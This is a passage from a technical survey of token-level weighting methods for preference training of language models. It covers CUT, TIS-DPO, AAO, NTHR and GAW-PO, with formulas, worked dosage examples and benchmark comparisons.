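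One possible remedy is to sort edits by purpose. *GitHub Typo Corpus* (2019) sampled 200 edits each in English, Chinese and Japanese and classified them as mechanical, spelling, grammatical or semantic. The corpus was meant to contain only typing errors, so semantic edits, which change the meaning, were to be removed. A penalty on factual errors would need to keep the semantic edits and remove the rest. Even then, a change of meaning is not always a correction, since the user may have decided to say something else.

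Telling an error from a preference usually requires information from outside the two texts. For program code, CodeQL can provide this information by checking whether an edit removed a vulnerability. For a medical note, a program or a reviewer could compare each edit with the recorded conversation. If the patient said 10 mg and the rejected note said 20 mg, the "20" was an error. If the conversation supports both wordings, the edit is probably a matter of taste, and the rejected word needs no penalty.

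## Weighting rejected tokens by degree instead of masking them

A mask penalizes each rejected token either fully or not at all, even when the evidence about that token is weak. Several methods instead multiply each token's penalty by a weight. A mask is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. The methods differ in how finely they grade the penalty and in the evidence they use to judge whether a token is at fault.

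### Evidence from a written criticism

*Reasons to Reject?* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) proposed Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT), which needs no corrected text. Each training example consists of an instruction x, a response and a written judgment of the response. For a faulty response, the model computes each token's probability twice, once given the true criticism j⁻ and once given false praise j⁺. Because the model is prompted for a response that fits the judgment, a faulty token should be more probable given the criticism. In the paper's example, a wrongly lower-case "a" is far more probable given the criticism than given the praise.

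CUT marks a token as faulty if

p(token | x, j⁻) > λ · p(token | x, j⁺)

where the constant λ sets how strict the test is. Unmarked tokens get the ordinary loss, and each marked token gets

−α · p(token | x, j⁻)^γ · log(1 − p(token | x))

with constants α and γ. (Both formulas leave out the preceding words.) CUT thus selects tokens with a hard mask but grades the penalty on them. With γ = 1, a marked token with probability 0.9 after the criticism gets three times the weight of one with 0.3.

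A criticism might expose faults that a comparison of two texts misses. If a reviewer writes that the note "Fish oil." lacks a dose, the full stop should be more probable after that criticism than after praise, so CUT could penalise it. But the judgments have to name faults. CUT did poorly with the judgments in the UltraFeedback dataset, which are mostly praise, and improved when GPT-4 wrote critical judgments of the same responses.

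Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-chat 13B on 1,317 judged responses to general instructions and, separately, on 10,827 judged summaries:

| Variant | TruthfulQA | Summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.44 | 23.44 |
| Full CUT | 52.58 | 40.12 |
| Without the graded factor | 48.84 | 40.05 |
| Penalty on every token of a faulty response | did not converge | did not converge |

Selecting which tokens to penalize was essential. Removing the graded factor lowered the TruthfulQA score by 3.7 points but made almost no difference on the other test. Because the factor is never above 1, removing it also strengthens the overall penalty, which could explain some of the drop.

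They also had the model rewrite the dataset's existing responses to address the criticism, then trained it with DPO on the pairs of original and rewritten responses. The resulting model scored 51.51 on TruthfulQA, close to CUT, but did worse in general chat. CUT helped less on a newer model, raising the TruthfulQA score of Llama-3 8B only from 51.65 to 51.82, compared with 53.09 to 55.45 for Llama-2-chat 70B.

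A 2026 method called SDPO also compares predictions with and without feedback. As *MulFeRL* (2026) describes it, a copy of the model that has read the feedback acts as a teacher for the model that has not. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) gives the reward for each token v in the vocabulary as

r(v) = log q(v | x, preceding words, z) − log p(v | x, preceding words)

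where z is the feedback, such as a compiler error, and q is the teacher. The feedback here helps the teacher answer well, so a faulty token becomes less probable, the reverse of CUT. The formula also scores tokens that do not appear in the response, so it specifies where the freed probability should go.

### Evidence from two contrasting models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, compare the predictions of two models, one biased towards good responses (π⁺) and one towards bad ones (π⁻). For each token they compute

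c = log( π⁺(token) / π⁻(token) ), limited to the range from −0.5 to 1.5

The token's weight in the DPO loss is exp(c) in the preferred text and exp(−c) in the rejected text. If the good model gives a rejected token probability 0.4 and the bad model gives it 0.2, its weight is 0.5. If the probabilities were swapped, c would be −0.69, but the limit would raise it to −0.5, so the weight would be 1.65. No rejected token's weight falls below 0.22.

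These weights affect the tokens before the divergence point, where the terms of plain DPO cancel. In TIS-DPO, a shared token has weight exp(c) in the preferred text and exp(−c) in the rejected one. With c = 0.1, the difference leaves a net reward of 0.20, so the model learns to favour opening words that the good model prefers.

Liu and colleagues built the two models in three ways. The cheapest uses one model with opposite prompts, such as "You are a harmless Assistant" and "You are a harmful Assistant". The second fine-tunes one copy of the model on the preferred texts and another on the rejected ones. The third trains one copy with DPO and another with DPO on swapped pairs. The table shows the share of Llama-2 7B's answers that a safety classifier accepted after training on each of two preference datasets:

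| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 56.7% |
| TIS-DPO, opposite prompts | 75.9% | 55.9% |
| TIS-DPO, separate fine-tuning | 89.6% | 81.4% |
| TIS-DPO, DPO and reversed DPO | 96.7% | 92.6% |

The best version requires two extra training runs before the main one. Opposite prompts barely helped here. Liu and colleagues attribute this to texts that differ from what the model would write. When the model generated the training pairs, 68.3% of answers were safe with opposite prompts, compared with 49.8% with DPO. That is encouraging for drafts that users correct, since the model being trained often wrote them.

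Random weights cut the share of safe answers to 21%, far below DPO's share. This comparison makes the estimated weights look better than a fair control would, because Liu and colleagues drew the random weights from between −0.5 and 1.5. If the draws were uniform, about a quarter of the weights would be negative, and a negative weight rewards a rejected token and penalises a preferred one.

The same kind of evidence can be used to build a hard mask. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) penalises only the k% of rejected tokens that a trained model suppresses most relative to its starting point.

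### Evidence from similar words

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, keep the comparison of the two texts but replace exact matching with a measure of similarity. Their method, AAO, takes each token's input embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token before the model has processed any context. It finds the most similar token anywhere in the other text and turns the similarity S into a weight, using two thresholds a and b:

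| Similarity to the closest token | Weight |
|---|---|
| S above a | (1 − S)² |
| S between b and a | 1 |
| S below b | 1 + S |

An exact copy has S = 1 and weight 0. A synonym also gets a low weight if its embedding is similar enough, which could protect some of the harmless rewording that a mask penalises. Oddly, in the last row, a token with no similar counterpart gets a lower weight than one with a weak counterpart. One printed formula also needs correcting, because it rescales each token's similarities so that the best match always scores 1, which would set every weight to zero. The accompanying description instead rescales over all similarities between the two texts, which avoids this.

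In their 2025 tests, Li, Yin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on UltraFeedback. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, was 41.0% with AAO, 26.0% with DPO and 25.4% with random weights. For the Mistral-7B base model, the rate rose from 8.1% with DPO to 13.6% with AAO. Training took only 0.4% longer. AAO also adds an auxiliary loss that raises the preferred text's log-probability. If that loss trains the whole model and not just the thresholds, the weights account for only part of the gain.

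Input embeddings ignore context, and Dutulescu and colleagues object that AAO therefore treats a wrong token as shared whenever the same token occurs anywhere in the preferred text. In their arithmetic example, the rejected text uses "2" as the wrong operand, but the preferred text has a "2" elsewhere, so AAO does not penalize the mistake. A sequence alignment would often avoid this error because it matches tokens in order.

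*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) matches tokens by their hidden states, which do depend on context. But it rests on nearly the opposite assumption, arguing that closely matched tokens deserve more weight because the content most relevant to a question, such as a direct answer, tends to appear in both responses. This may suit two independent answers, but in a lightly edited pair, most close matches are words the editor didn't change.

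### Evidence from gradients

Penalising one of two similar words doesn't always harm the other. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) estimates the harm directly. Deng and colleagues studied GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to a question and training rewards the correct ones and penalises the wrong ones. Every token in a wrong answer gets the same penalty. They found that correct answers often gained little probability from a training step, and sometimes lost some, much as in likelihood displacement.

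Their remedy, NTHR, scores each token of a wrong answer against all tokens of the correct answers:

s = Σ (e · e′)(h · h′)

Here h and h′ are the hidden embeddings at the two positions. The prediction error e has one entry per vocabulary token, which is 1 minus the predicted probability for the token in the text and the negative of the predicted probability for every other token. Each term is the inner product of the two tokens' gradients if training could change only the output lists W. A high score means that penalising the token would also lower the probability of the correct answers.

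When a token's score exceeds a threshold, NTHR multiplies its penalty by 2 · |0.5 − r|, where r is the share of answers that were correct. The penalty falls to zero if half the answers were correct and to 80% of its original size if nine in ten were. In one wrong answer, the model counted eight odd primes below 30 instead of nine because it had left 29 out of a list. The high-scoring tokens in that answer included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to correct steps.

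NTHR raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for every model tested, all of which had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The average rose from 41.14 to 41.94 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 33.88 to 36.30 for Qwen2.5-3B. These gains depend on few questions. One benchmark has only 30 problems, and a single extra correct answer there accounts for 0.67 of the 1.5B model's 0.80-point gain. Softening the penalty on every wrong-answer token lowered that model's average to 40.00, which suggests that the choice of tokens matters. The scoring took about 4% of the training time.

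*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) takes its gradients from a reward model instead. In one example, a response names a search engine without enough clues to identify it, and "Google" gets a larger penalty. In another, a response lists rainforest precipitation as "Tap water", and the method puts a high weight on "water", although "Tap" is arguably the mistake.

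### How GAW-PO computes its weights

Dutulescu and colleagues apply the gradient idea to DPO in GAW-PO. They keep the preferred text's terms as they are and multiply each rejected token's log-ratio by a weight that they compute before training:

1. For each pair, compute a gradient direction g⁺ that would make the preferred text more probable. Average these directions over the whole dataset to get a global direction.
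2. For each rejected token t, compute the gradient gₜ⁻ of its log-probability.
3. Take the inner product of gₜ⁻ with the pair's own direction and with the global one, and keep the larger value as the score sₜ.
4. Divide each score by the largest absolute score in the same rejected text, and turn the result into a weight.
5. Train with the weighted DPO loss, leaving the weights fixed.

The formulas for the preferred direction and the weight are

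g⁺ = Σ ∇ log p(token) / ( 2 · (1 − p(token)) )

wₜ = σ( −sₜ / max |s| )

The division in the first formula compensates for the small gradients of tokens the model already predicts confidently. Without it, a few surprising tokens would determine the direction.

A positive score means that raising the rejected token's probability would also raise the preferred text's. Penalising that token would therefore make the preferred text less likely, so GAW-PO gives it a low weight. The weight is higher when the score is negative, because raising the token's probability would then lower the preferred text's. The global direction can protect wording that is useful across the dataset from the penalty, even if this preferred text lacks it, but the pair's own direction gave the larger value for 79% of rejected tokens.

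The division in step 4 keeps the input to σ between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Dutulescu and colleagues instead describe the weights as ranging from 0 to 1, with conflicting tokens close to 1. The largest weight in a text is at most 2.7 times the smallest. GAW-PO therefore never fully exempts a correct token from the penalty, and it weakens the penalty on every wrong one.

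The preferred text keeps a weight of 1, so the shared opening no longer cancels. Each token in the opening gets a net reward of 1 − wₜ, which is at least 0.27. This makes GAW-PO more like SALT and DPO-Positive, which also train on shared words.

### One correction under three methods

The earlier dose example, in which "Take 20 mg daily" becomes "Take 10 mg daily", shows how the evidence changes the penalty. All inputs are invented. The token probabilities are the same as before, with a third possible dose at 0.10. For AAO, the embeddings of "20" and "10" have a similarity of 0.7, and the thresholds are a = 0.6 and b = 0.3. For GAW-PO, only the output lists W can change, and the global direction has no effect. The value of h · h′ is 1 for identical contexts, 0.9 for contexts that differ only in the dose, and 0 otherwise.

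At the dose, the prediction error for "20" is 0.40 on "20", −0.30 on "10" and −0.10 on the third dose. For "10" it is −0.60, 0.70 and −0.10. The inner product is −0.24 − 0.21 + 0.01 = −0.44, and dividing by 2 · (1 − 0.30) gives a score of −0.31. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Rejected token | Hard mask | AAO weight | GAW-PO score | GAW-PO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
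| 20 | 1 | 0.09 | −0.31 | 0.64 |
| mg | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| daily | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The hard mask is exactly right here. AAO nearly removes the penalty on the only error, because the two numbers have similar embeddings. If their similarity were 0.5, the weight would be 1, so the result depends on how the model happens to represent numbers. GAW-PO gives "20" the highest weight because it competes with "10" for the same position, but it still penalises the correct words.

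Even so, GAW-PO fixes DPO's side effect on "daily". When changes carried over fully between the two contexts, DPO gave the word's logit a net push of −0.20. GAW-PO puts a weight of 0.27 on the penalty, which makes the push 0.40 − 0.16 = +0.24, so the logit rises. But part of the benefit comes from weakening the penalty everywhere, since a weight of 0.489 on every rejected token, the average that Dutulescu and colleagues measured, would also make the push positive, at +0.11.

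Insertions give a different ranking. When the rejected text is "chest pain" and the preferred text is "Denies chest pain.", a hard mask marks no rejected token, and AAO gives both rejected words a weight of zero because each has an exact copy in the preferred text. In GAW-PO, the rejected "chest" competes with "Denies" as the first word, which lowers its score. The later "chest" in the preferred text raises that score back up by an amount that depends on how similar the model's embeddings are at the two positions.

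### Tests of GAW-PO

Dutulescu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 preference pairs. They evaluated it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, programming and question answering, with three runs per method. The table shows the average and the three benchmarks where GAW-PO differed most from DPO: BBH (reasoning), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (hard science questions).

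| Method | Average | BBH | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.86 | 44.40 | 20.30 | 31.47 |
| DPO | 41.02 | 45.45 | 21.36 | 33.26 |
| AAO | 40.52 | 44.87 | 20.92 | 30.88 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 | 45.33 | 21.88 | 34.08 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 | 49.81 | 24.78 | 29.76 |

GAW-PO had the best score on 8 of the 11 benchmarks. Its average was 0.97 points above DPO and 0.65 above TIS-DPO, the next-best method. Most of the gain came from BBH and LiveCodeBench, and on GPQA the trained model scored below the starting model. AAO did worse than plain DPO in this comparison, unlike in its own paper, but Dutulescu and colleagues fixed its thresholds instead of learning them.

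The learning rate may explain much of GAW-PO's lead. GAW-PO used a rate of 0.00001, five times that of DPO and most of the other baselines. In a separate experiment, Dutulescu and colleagues trained both DPO and GAW-PO at the higher rate and varied β, which limits the model's drift. The two methods performed similarly at high values of β.

They separated as β fell. DPO peaked at about β = 0.02 and lost almost all its ability at β = 0.002, while GAW-PO reached its best average there, 47.82. To find out whether the placement of the weights mattered, Dutulescu and colleagues also trained models with uniform and random weights at that setting:

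| Weights on rejected tokens (β = 0.002) | Average | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |

Halving the penalty on every token prevented most of the collapse. Choosing the weights by gradient added another 2.09 points on average, and more than half of that came from HumanEval+, a programming benchmark. The HumanEval+ score may be an unstable measure of the quality of the weights. When Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the single global direction with the centres of two clusters of preferred gradients, the score fell to 63.01, about the level of uniform weights. With four or eight clusters it returned to about 75.6, and the overall averages (47.94 and 47.89) were almost the same as with one direction.

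The printed examples fit the idea that the penalty should be concentrated near the divergence point. One prompt asked for drug combinations as a JSON array and no other text. The rejected response wrapped the array in code-block markers, and GAW-PO put a large weight on the opening marker and a smaller one on the closing marker, which only completes the mistake. It also put large weights on the start of an invented drug combination and small ones on the tokens that finished the names. The same opening marker got a low weight in a response to a prompt without the JSON-only instruction. When a response misclassified chemical compounds, "acid" got a high weight where it was wrong and a low one where it was right. Input embeddings could not make these distinctions. A hard mask would penalise every differing token after the first mistake equally.

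Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for one training run. Calculating a separate gradient over all 7 billion parameters for every token would be impractical, so Dutulescu and colleagues reduced the computation by measuring gradients in a smaller set of about 160 million parameters, built from the main components of the model's weight matrices. They also used a form of differentiation that gives the inner products for a whole text in one pass, without storing each token's gradient. Developers can reuse the token weights for later runs on the same data. But these weights describe the model before training, and a token that conflicted with the preferred text at the start may not conflict later.

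### Soft weights and masks on the same edits

None of these studies compares soft weights with a masked unlikelihood loss on the same edited texts. GAW-PO was trained on general preference data, and its baselines include no method that masks shared tokens. The example pairs printed in the paper look like separate answers rather than an answer and its corrected version.

CUT has the closest loss to this method, since its ablation compares graded and ungraded unlikelihood penalties on the same marked tokens, but the marks come from written criticisms. *TLCR* (2024) has the closest data. A stronger model revised each response, and a program labelled the tokens by finding the smallest set of edits between the two versions. Another model learned to predict these labels, and its confidence became a continuous reward for each token. This reward worked better than all-or-nothing token rewards, but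 the comparison used reinforcement learning, where the model being trained learns from its own new answers instead of directly from the edited pair.
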